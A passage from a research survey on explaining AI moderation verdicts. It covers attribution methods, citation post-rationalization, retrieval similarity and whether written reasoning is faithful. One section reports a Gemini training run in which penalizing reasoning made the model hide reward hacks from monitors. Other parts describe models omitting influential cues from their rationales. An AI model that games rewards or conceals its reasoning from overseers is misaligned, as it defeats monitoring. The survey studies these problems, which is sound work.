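The surrogate predicts log-odds of 1.25 for the actual prompt, but the true value is 0.5. It counts both bans in full, although the second adds nothing to the first. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that surrogates can fail this way when parts of the context interact.

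Their own method estimates all the leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. It has a mathematical guarantee if the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt are gradually suppressed. But their implementation suppresses text by adjusting the model's attention, so an outside auditor could not use it on a closed model. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with a model of about one billion parameters.

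*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the model's whole output distribution changes when a sentence is left out. The method needs no surrogate or gradients. But the distance has no sign, so for a verdict with two possible labels, the score would not show that C counted against removal.

The most useful fact for the writer is that the platform would have kept the post up if neither ban had been in the prompt. None of these scores gives this fact directly, but with so few passages, the engineer can read it from the table of eight runs and report it in a sentence.

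### When the text and the model's training disagree

Deleting a retrieved passage shows how much the verdict depends on its presence, but not always whether the model used it. If the model would have removed the post without any rules, deleting a rule doesn't change the verdict, even if the model followed that rule when it was there. Replacing the rule with its opposite is more informative, because the model must then either follow the reversed rule and keep the post or go against it and remove the post.

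Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply this idea to factual questions. They choose a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false number and on memory if it repeats the original.

On one set of questions, six models answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for one with about 15 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, had the highest rate.

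The rate also depended on how far the false date was from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. By analogy, a model may be more likely to override a rule that departs far from ordinary norms, but this has not been tested for moderation.

These rates are much lower than in Class-RAG, which kept about 88% of its unsafe verdicts when the examples contradicted them. The tasks are very different, since a date is a single fact, while harmfulness is a judgement on which developers train models heavily. A platform therefore has to test its own system rather than rely on figures from question-answering research. The models Abbas and colleagues tested are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

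Deletion methods were poor at identifying answers that came from the model's memory. Leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance, and ContextCite had 0.507 on the one model it was tested on. The best method, which compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79.

Even that approach mainly detects which answers the model can produce without the passages. One Qwen model could produce 220 of the original answers this way, but when the passages contained a false number, its answer followed them in 191 of those cases. So if an engineer finds that a model would have removed a post without any rule, they cannot conclude that it did not use the rule it was given.

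In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model also produced an unexpected kind of answer, which included the false number from the passage, the number from its training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. A moderation system that recorded such warnings could alert the policy team to a conflict between its rules and the model's training.

### Citations chosen after the answer

Some systems prompt the language model to cite the passage it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite a document that supports the answer, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

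Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to give answers with citations. They took a few words from a cited statement, added them to a different document that contained no other support for the statement, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was chosen at random.

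Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control without the planted words. The control matters because a model may cite the altered document for other reasons. When the answer already cited the document for another sentence, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them.

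The planted words moved the citation to a relevant but previously uncited document in 10.7% of cases overall and in up to 14.8% on questions about Wikipedia. The control's rate was zero by construction, so it does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The two studies used different models and counted cases differently. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary, although Ledger's own article was still in the prompt.

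The citation moved to the altered document because of matching words, although the answer had not changed and the original source was still available. The citation is therefore weak evidence of where the answer came from, even if citing a document that contains part of the claim could be called careless rather than dishonest.

Evidence from inside a model supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which parts of the network affected citing. An important early step was matching a name in the question to the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

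They could also change the citations while leaving the answers almost untouched. A 20% boost to the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations. This suggests that answering and citing can be parallel processes. The study covers one small model and simple questions, but a moderation model could similarly cite the vermin rule because the post contains "vermin", regardless of what led to the verdict.

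The usual check does not catch this problem. It tests whether the cited passage supports the statement, much as a user would check whether the cited rule covers the post. Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic version did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or was based on the passages. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory.

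Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG to give its verdict first, then a citation, then its reasoning, and in operation they stop it after the verdict to save time. In one training example, a text about a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel is labeled "unsafe", and the citation is an unsafe example about a surgeon. The safe examples in the same prompt also describe surgeons at work, in nearly the same words. The citation is correct in that the two texts are similar, but it does not explain why the unsafe examples outweighed the safe ones.

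### Why the search returned these passages

Even if the verdict depends on a retrieved passage, a full explanation has to cover why the search chose that passage. The search compares embeddings, so its choice is as opaque as an embedding classifier's score. Class-RAG uses an encoder called DRAGON to produce these embeddings. When Chen and colleagues replaced DRAGON with an encoder that Meta had trained on moderation data, the average score on their test texts, including disguised versions, fell from 0.938 to 0.912.

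The language model does not always use the passage that ranks highest in the search. Randl and colleagues compared passages' search rankings with the models' use of them, for combinations of two encoders (one a version of DRAGON) and three language models. The language models often ignored the top-ranked passage or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, such mismatches among the top three passages affected more than 70% of questions. A notice that shows only the top-ranked passage may therefore show the wrong rule.

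A similarity score depends on both texts, so an explanation of it has to score pairs of words, one from each text. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) introduced a method for this.

The basic idea is easiest to see when the encoder averages its token vectors. If the post has n tokens with final vectors hᵢ and the policy entry has m tokens with final vectors gⱼ, the dot product of the two embeddings is

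x·y = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ·gⱼ.

Every pair of tokens contributes one term. ColBERT, a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token, uses a similar sum. For each token in the query it takes only the best match in the document,

Σᵢ maxⱼ hᵢ·gⱼ,

so anyone can see which tokens it matched. But Opitz and colleagues warn that such matches can mislead. The final vector for "vermin" also reflects the rest of the sentence, so a match between two vectors isn't necessarily a match between the two words.

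The 2023 method therefore goes back to the encoder's input and, like integrated gradients, follows the change from a neutral text to the real one. The contribution of token i in the post and token j in the entry is

Aᵢⱼ = [Jᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] · [Kⱼ(yⱼ − y′ⱼ)].

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the input vectors of the two tokens, x′ᵢ and y′ⱼ are their neutral counterparts, and Jᵢ and Kⱼ are the average rates at which the embeddings change as the inputs move from the neutral vectors to the actual ones. Each bracket is one token's share of its text's embedding, and the dot product measures how well the two shares match.

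In the exact version, the contributions add up to the similarity score, but developers have to train the encoder further. An approximate version works on existing encoders. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the approach to pairs of different encoders, such as one for images and one for captions. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) also scores pairs of tokens, but uses BiLRP, which passes the similarity score back through the network layer by layer.

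These methods need two backward passes through the encoder for each number in the embedding. An embedding of 384 numbers therefore takes 768 passes, which is manageable for an appeal but too slow to run on every post.

For the running example, suppose the engineer wants to know why the original search found the vermin rule and missed the exception.

| Word in the post | Word in the policy entry | Contribution |
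|---|---|---|
| "vermin" | "vermin" (rule) | 0.30 |
| "immigrants" | "immigration" (rule) | 0.20 |
| All other pairs | (rule) | 0.12 |
| **Total for the rule** | | **0.62** |
| "ashamed" | "criticise" (exception) | 0.10 |
| "calls" | "language" (exception) | 0.05 |
| All other pairs | (exception) | 0.16 |
| **Total for the exception** | | **0.31** |

The rule scores higher because of shared words, while "ashamed" and "criticise" match only weakly. The engineer could add examples of insults being condemned to the exception's wording. To explain why an entry is missing, the engineer needs both halves of the table, because a score of 0.31 would have been enough for retrieval if the other entries had scored lower. In the Contextual Policy Engine, a second model also re-sorts the results, so the similarity scores would explain only which entries reached the shortlist.

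Real encoders also seem to rely too much on shared words. Randl and colleagues used integrated gradients on their two encoders and found that the encoders selected documents largely by keywords shared with the question. Opitz and colleagues cite a study in which similarity depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs. In another study, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A search may therefore return the same rules for "Immigrants are vermin" and "Immigrants are not vermin".

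Pair scores have the same basic limits as word scores. Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any of these methods as the one true explanation and suggest using them as separate pieces of evidence. An engineer can also test retrieval directly by changing a word and checking which entries the search returns. This requires running only the encoder.

A word in the post can affect the verdict in two ways, because the language model reads it and because it changes which passages the search finds. To separate these effects, the engineer could change "vermin" to "names" in the running post, giving "Anyone who calls immigrants names should be ashamed," and then run the model once with the original passages and once with a new search. If the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −0.5 with the original passages and to −1.5 with the new search, half of the total fall comes from how the model reads the post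 and half from the new passages. If most of it came from the passages, repairing the search would help more than retraining the language model.

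## Do a language model's written reasons report what decided the case?

Many language models can write out how they applied a rule. A model that removes the post "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed" might write that the post compares immigrants to vermin, that the policy bans such comparisons, and that no exception applies. Those sentences could have influenced the removal only if the model wrote them before it decided.

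A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Let x be the prompt, v the verdict and r the written reasons. For a model that gives its verdict first, the probability of a particular verdict with particular reasons is

P(v | x) × P(r | x, v).

For a model that reasons first, it is

P(r | x) × P(v | x, r).

In the first formula, the verdict's probability does not contain r, so changing the reasons could not change the verdict. In the second, it contains both r and x, so the reasons can affect the verdict, but the model can still base its verdict directly on the post and make little use of the reasons it has just written.

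### Reasons written after the verdict

In chain of thought, the usual method, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Meta's Class-RAG instead gives its verdict first and normally stops there. Chen and colleagues use the probability that its first token is "unsafe" as the score, so any reasons it wrote afterward could not affect the verdict.

The reasons that Class-RAG was trained on have the same weakness. Like the explanations in its library, they came from a larger model, Llama-3-70b, which received the label first. Class-RAG therefore learned to imitate reasons written to justify a given label, whether or not the label was correct.

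A reason given after a decision can still be true. Someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove and then says "it was hot" is right about the cause, even though saying it did not make the hand move. An engineer can check such a reason with a counterfactual test, as with any other explanation.

If a platform stores only verdicts and asks a model for reasons when a user appeals, those reasons are also written after the decision. Running the original model again with a request for reasons does not solve this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, points out that asking for an explanation can itself change a model's prediction. The second run may then explain a different decision from the one under appeal.

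In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, decisions and asked them only to explain them. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually the person's name. A model's explanations of the two versions differed by an average of 30 words (median 13.5) and 3.7 distinct reasons. The length differences were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B.

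Veldanda ignored which explanation was longer, so these figures do not measure bias against any one group. If one group's explanations were ten words longer in half of the pairs and ten words shorter in the other half, the average difference would be ten words, although neither group would be worse off overall. Two names from the same group might also produce different explanations, so the study needs that comparison as a baseline. When Veldanda did look at direction, different groups were disadvantaged in different ways. For a platform, the finding still means that two users whose posts broke the same rule could get notices of different quality because of their names.

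Veldanda also had each model defend the opposite decision and measured how much the explanation changed:

1 − cos(explanation of the decision, explanation of its opposite).

A value near zero suggests a generic explanation that would fit either decision. A high value is less informative, since a model that has been told the verdict can easily adapt its text to match. Veldanda calls the measure a heuristic, not proof of faithfulness. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 78% to 95%. Neither instruction significantly changed the differences in style.

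### Moderators that reason first

In October 2025, OpenAI released two moderation models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator supplies a written policy and a post, and the model writes a chain of thought followed by a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the chain of thought as a way for developers to understand how the model reaches its decisions. On the larger model's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI promises "increased trust in policy decisions".

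OpenAI is more cautious in the accompanying *Technical Report* (2025). It did not train the written reasoning directly, and it warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. For the example post, the model might cite an exception that the platform never wrote. A moderator can catch this error by checking the policy. But the explanation may still be faithful, because the model may really have based its verdict on the invented exception.

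The technical report covers the models' accuracy, resistance to manipulation, factual errors and social biases. It includes no test of whether the verdicts depended on the written reasoning.

OpenAI based the models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' correct judgments. OpenAI writes that this taught the tool to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, a sound argument and a poor one that reach the same label receive the same reward.

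The reasons also cover only part of the process. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. The written reasoning does not explain why a classifier selected a text, and texts that the classifier did not select have no written reasoning.

The person who wrote the post is also unlikely to read the reasoning. OpenAI says the raw text is for developers and safety practitioners, and that general users should not see it. A platform that follows this advice has to write a separate notice. If a model drafts that notice from the finished reasoning, the user receives another text written after the verdict.

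### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. The method, often called a hint test, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that an expert prefers it.
3. Run the model again and check whether it switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. If it does, check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

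Turpin and colleagues did influential early work of this kind in 2023. According to Veldanda, they asked questions designed to reveal stereotypes and found that models often gave answers driven by a stereotype, then justified them without mentioning the feature that had influenced the answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others extended this research to newer models trained to reason before answering. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that these models also seldom mentioned the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

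A platform could run the test on its own system. Suppose it takes 1,000 posts that the model permits and adds to each prompt the line "An earlier reviewer marked this post as a violation." The verdict switches to "violation" for 120 posts. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the platform also reruns the original prompts, and 20 verdicts switch. The added line therefore accounts for about 100 of the 120 switches. If the reasoning mentions the earlier reviewer in 30 of the 120 cases, then it reports the line's influence in at most about 30% of the cases where the line changed the verdict.

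The post in the running example might be one of the remaining cases. Without the earlier reviewer's note, the model permits the post and writes that it condemns an insult. With the note added, the model removes the post and writes that it compares immigrants to vermin. A moderator who saw only the second rationale would think the model had misread the post, when the note had changed the decision.

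Moderation prompts can contain such cues without anyone planting them. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* included the account's biography, stated country and follower count. An engineer could change only the country and check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasoning mentions the country.

A hint test can show that a rationale omits something, but it cannot show that the rationale is complete, because it covers only the cues that someone thought to try. If a cue leaves the verdict unchanged, the test gives little evidence about whether the reasoning would have disclosed the cue's influence. If the reasoning mentions the cue, that alone does not prove that the cue affected the verdict.

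Asking a model whether it was biased can't replace the test, because Qwen3-4B answered that question poorly in Wang and colleagues' hate speech audit.

### When labels change the reasons

Tapwal and colleagues applied the idea to language models acting as judges, a role close to a moderator's. Each judge compared two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and the other produced by an older program that extracted sentences from the document. The researchers changed the labels on the summaries but kept the texts the same.

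| Condition | Labels the judge received | A possible version for moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | The post without account details |
| Truth | The real source of each summary | The account's real history |
| Flip | The two sources swapped | Another account's history |
| Placebo | A credible badge with no information | A meaningless "priority" tag |
| Reveal-After | Swapped sources, then the real ones | A false history, then a correction |

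A judge that relies only on the texts should give the same verdict and similar reasons in every condition. Tapwal and colleagues measured the two separately. For the reasons, they took the cases in which swapping the labels had not changed the verdict and calculated how far the explanation had moved:

δ = (1 − cos(explanation with swapped labels, explanation without labels)) / 2.

A score of 0 means the embeddings of the two explanations point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The researchers also checked whether the wording had moved towards the description that the false label favoured.

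They found that labels and empty badges substantially affected the judges' explanations. Signs of confidence and greater length also shifted both verdicts and reasons, even when the two summaries were identical. Similarly, a moderator might remove the example post whether or not it came with a note about earlier violations, but call its tone "hostile" only when the note was there. An audit of verdicts alone would miss this change in the explanation, and the post's writer would receive a worse justification. The drift score needs a baseline because two explanations can differ even when the labels stay the same. An engineer can get one by running the judge twice without labels.

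Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes short notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source document. It cannot edit the notes afterwards and must score the summaries from the notes alone. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to labels than under the basic method.

A moderation system could do something similar for the running post. The model would first quote "calls immigrants vermin" as the possible comparison and "should be ashamed" as the writer's attitude to it. A separate run would then reach a verdict from these notes and the policy, without the post or the account details. A moderator could therefore read all the information about the post that the second run received. The notes would not explain how the first run chose its quotations. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' adjective scores have the same limitation.

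### Interrupting and editing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. An engineer stops the model after each sentence, forces it to give a verdict and records the probability of a violation. If the probability hardly moves, the model had settled on its verdict before it wrote anything. Here are two invented models that write the same reasons for removing the running post:

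| Reasoning so far | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| "The post links immigrants with vermin." | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| + "The policy bans comparing people to vermin." | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| + "No exception applies." | 0.83 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both models remove the post and give the same explanation. Model A would have removed it even without writing an explanation, while model B removes it only after falsely writing that no exception applies. The engineer can replace that sentence with "The exception for condemnation applies" and see whether the verdict changes. Model B's verdict probably would, and the fix would be to make the model check exceptions more carefully, but better reasoning might not change model A's verdict.

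Tapwal and colleagues credit Lanham and co-authors with measures based on such early answers. Veldanda summarizes that work as finding that models' reliance on their written reasoning varied with the task and model size, and that larger models often relied on it less. But the test shows only whether the written words affected the verdict, so Model A's reasons could still describe what happened inside the network before it began to write.

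Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests which delete or alter text suit language models. A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, and a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change its output. It may also rely on what it learned in training rather than on the text it is given, as when a model still predicts the sentiment of a text without any of the words that express it.

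Better experiments can address the first two problems. An engineer can run each version of the post 20 times and compare how many times each is removed, and can include trivial edits to see how much the verdict varies when the meaning stays the same. The third problem is partly a finding about the rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a rationale may be unfaithful if it attributes the verdict to certain words and deleting them doesn't change the verdict. As with word scores, a post with two insults is an exception, and the engineer has to delete both.

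### Penalizing what the model writes

A platform that finds bad reasons in its model's output may want to train them away. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Taking these shortcuts is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work.

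Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, there would be 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by a tenth, so anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

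In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen in moderation. Suppose reviewers grade a model's rationales and mark down any that mention the user's country. The model could learn to leave the country out of its reasons while still using it to decide. Removing the country from the prompt would be safer. If the model needs that information, the platform could penalize verdicts that change when only the country changes, which targets the decision rather than the wording. OpenAI's choice not to train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly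 has a similar justification, although this means some of the reasoning may misstate the policy.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at the time of its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. A platform that switches models therefore can't assume that the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

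### Does moderation require written reasoning?

Some researchers think the case against written reasoning is overstated. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that work by their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful. A common argument is that hint tests make omission easy, because a model can follow a hint without intermediate steps and so without writing about it. If a task is too long for the model to complete internally, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a reader can follow them.

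Tracking which side of a coin is up after many flips is a task of this sort. If a model writes down the state after each flip, its answer depends on that text. But training can make even this text hard to read. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a coin-flip experiment in which a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. Penalties that did not conflict with the task left the reasoning transparent. Google's run seems to have involved such a conflict, because the model could gain from a shortcut but lost reward for mentioning it.

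Much of moderation does not require written steps. Class-RAG separates safe from unsafe texts almost perfectly on its standard test by writing a single token. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, which write no reasons, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' CARO experiments, a model without written reasoning classified most of the texts correctly and came within about five points of the full method.

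Written steps are more likely to matter when a policy is unfamiliar or several rules interact. OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI developed it from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. All three can reason before they answer, so the comparison does not show how much writing the steps down helps. The low scores do suggest that in the cases where reasoning is most likely to matter, the verdict, and perhaps the reasoning, is often wrong.

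A platform can test which of its decisions depend on written reasoning. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that the larger model's average score on a general knowledge test in 14 languages rose from 78.1% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort, but it does not report how the settings affect moderation. An engineer could run a sample of posts at each setting and with the model forced to answer immediately, repeating each run to allow for chance. If a verdict changes only when the model has room to reason, the written steps probably contributed to it. If the verdict stays the same, the model may still have used its reasoning, even though it could have reached that verdict without it.

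To judge the example post, a model only has to identify the comparison, detect that the writer condemns it and apply the exception. A capable model could probably do all this before writing its first word. If it did, the reasons it writes for removing the post would need the same counterfactual tests as a word score or a retrieved rule.

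## Do explanations help moderators and users?

Even a faithful explanation can be useless to people if it doesn't help them do what they need to do. Moderators need to decide quickly whether the system made a mistake, users need to know whether to edit a post or appeal, and auditors need to find errors that recur across thousands of decisions. Most studies of moderators and users don't check whether the explanations were faithful, so they mainly show how explanations affect people.

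### Moderators' speed

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings: the post alone, the post with the rule it supposedly broke, and the post with phrases labelled by their role in the violation, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

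| What moderators saw | Change in time per post | Share who got faster | Share who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and rule | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | 20% | 28% |
| Post with labelled phrases | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 12% |

The moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post, so the labelled phrases saved 7.4% of their time, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Accuracy did not change significantly in either setting. All three moderators who slowed down with labelled phrases had started with that setting, when the material was new to them.

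Citing the rule saved no time, probably because experienced moderators already know the policy. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. A cited rule might help new moderators more. The labelled phrases also give more information than word scores, because each label connects a phrase to its part in the rule.

People wrote these explanations because the best available model was too unreliable (an F1 score of 53%). To imitate a real system, Calabrese and colleagues included harmless posts (10%) and posts with wrong explanations (another 10%). A less accurate system might save less time or none.

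### Highlighted words or written reasons

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two explanations of why a system had classified a product review as genuine or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text written by a language model. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort.

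Ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants probably expressed a general preference rather than separate judgements. Participants also had reason to like the language model's text, because Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews and told the model to use those cues. The model was prompted to make its own classification of the review, so its text did not describe how the highlighted classifier had decided. Nobody measured whether either explanation helped people catch mistakes.

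Naveed and colleagues expect highlighting to work better for hate speech, which has more distinctive vocabulary than fake reviews. Some participants wanted both formats, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight, much like the labels that helped Snapchat's moderators.

No study appears to have compared an embedding classifier's word scores with a retrieval-augmented moderator's explanations using the same people and posts. Naveed and colleagues come closest, but they studied reviews and measured opinions. Calabrese and colleagues compared a rule with labelled phrases on the same task, but neither the rule nor the phrases came from a working system.

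### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

Written reasons can also persuade people to accept a mistake. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) provided early evidence of this from 100 tweets. GPT-3 wrote arguments both for and against calling each tweet hateful, regardless of its original label. Participants then rated the tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

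| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided arguments changed the majority verdict on roughly 20% of tweets. Only three people rated each tweet in each condition, so some verdicts would have changed by chance. The shifts in the average ratings are firmer evidence.

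More recent studies also find that rationales influence people. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. GPT-4's explanations made them more confident and also moved them towards its answers when these differed from the reference labels. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales changed people's ratings even on common-sense questions, where they could have relied on their own knowledge.

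In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts and chose the law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help got correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on another.

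| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The small difference in accuracy when the AI was right may be due to chance. Even if it is real, arguments for and against would produce more correct choices overall whenever the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. But the reasons participants wrote did not improve. The study also cannot show whether a rationale persuades people to report a permitted post, because the researchers excluded participants who had reported harmless posts.

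Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanations and 27.5% when they saw only its answers. Even with explanations, they missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, and the reported figures imply that the AI alone was right 60% of the time. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

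In the running example, a moderator who sees only the rationale and the prohibition cannot check the argument without also seeing the exception. An argument for keeping the post could include that exception. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend treating a language model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, though they warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

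Two-sided explanations take time to read. In the GPT-3 study, the ones that misled people least averaged 173 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. That is more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole post. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with these explanations, 69 did not scroll to the end. A platform could reserve two-sided explanations for appeals and uncertain cases, where a moderator has more time.

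Human review needs more than better explanations to be meaningful. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviewed research on human involvement in moderation and identified 14 factors that influence whether that involvement is meaningful. The review treats people as necessary in designing and training automated systems as well as in deciding cases. In the running example, a moderator who restores the post but cannot get the missing exception added to the system will see the same mistake again.

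Building a rationale from records of the decision can make it easier to check. In *MoMoE* (2025), several specialized models vote on a Reddit comment, and the system records each vote and its confidence. GPT-4o turns this log into a short summary that flags disagreement, with the full log available underneath. The researchers checked 120 summaries by hand, and all matched the log. The log does not show why each model voted as it did, but a moderator can use it to see which cases need more attention.

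### What users do after a removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or bots had removed their posts. 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

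Explanations also seem to affect later behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of future removals. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots. A later study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the UF Warrington College of Business, found that users broke fewer rules and got more upvotes after a removal. Both effects were stronger when users received explanations.

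Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received from 2021 to 2025. They classed users whose posting fell sharply as self-censoring, those with a high rate of further removals as resisting, and the rest as compliant. Compliance was highest when the explanation came from a bot, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to bots seeming impersonal and less judgemental.

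Users also resisted less after messages that gave causal reasons and more after longer messages, especially when the messages concerned harmful or illegal content. But about 55% of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as a new account or too little "karma" (Reddit's reputation score). Only about 1% of all the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, so the results for posts like hate speech rest on a small part of the data.

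None of these Reddit studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often in communities with clear rules, where users would learn faster anyway. The studies also tested ordinary removal messages, not word scores or a language model's reasoning. They support giving users a clear reason but do not show that users need to know how a model reached its decision.

### When fixing the cited problem is not enough

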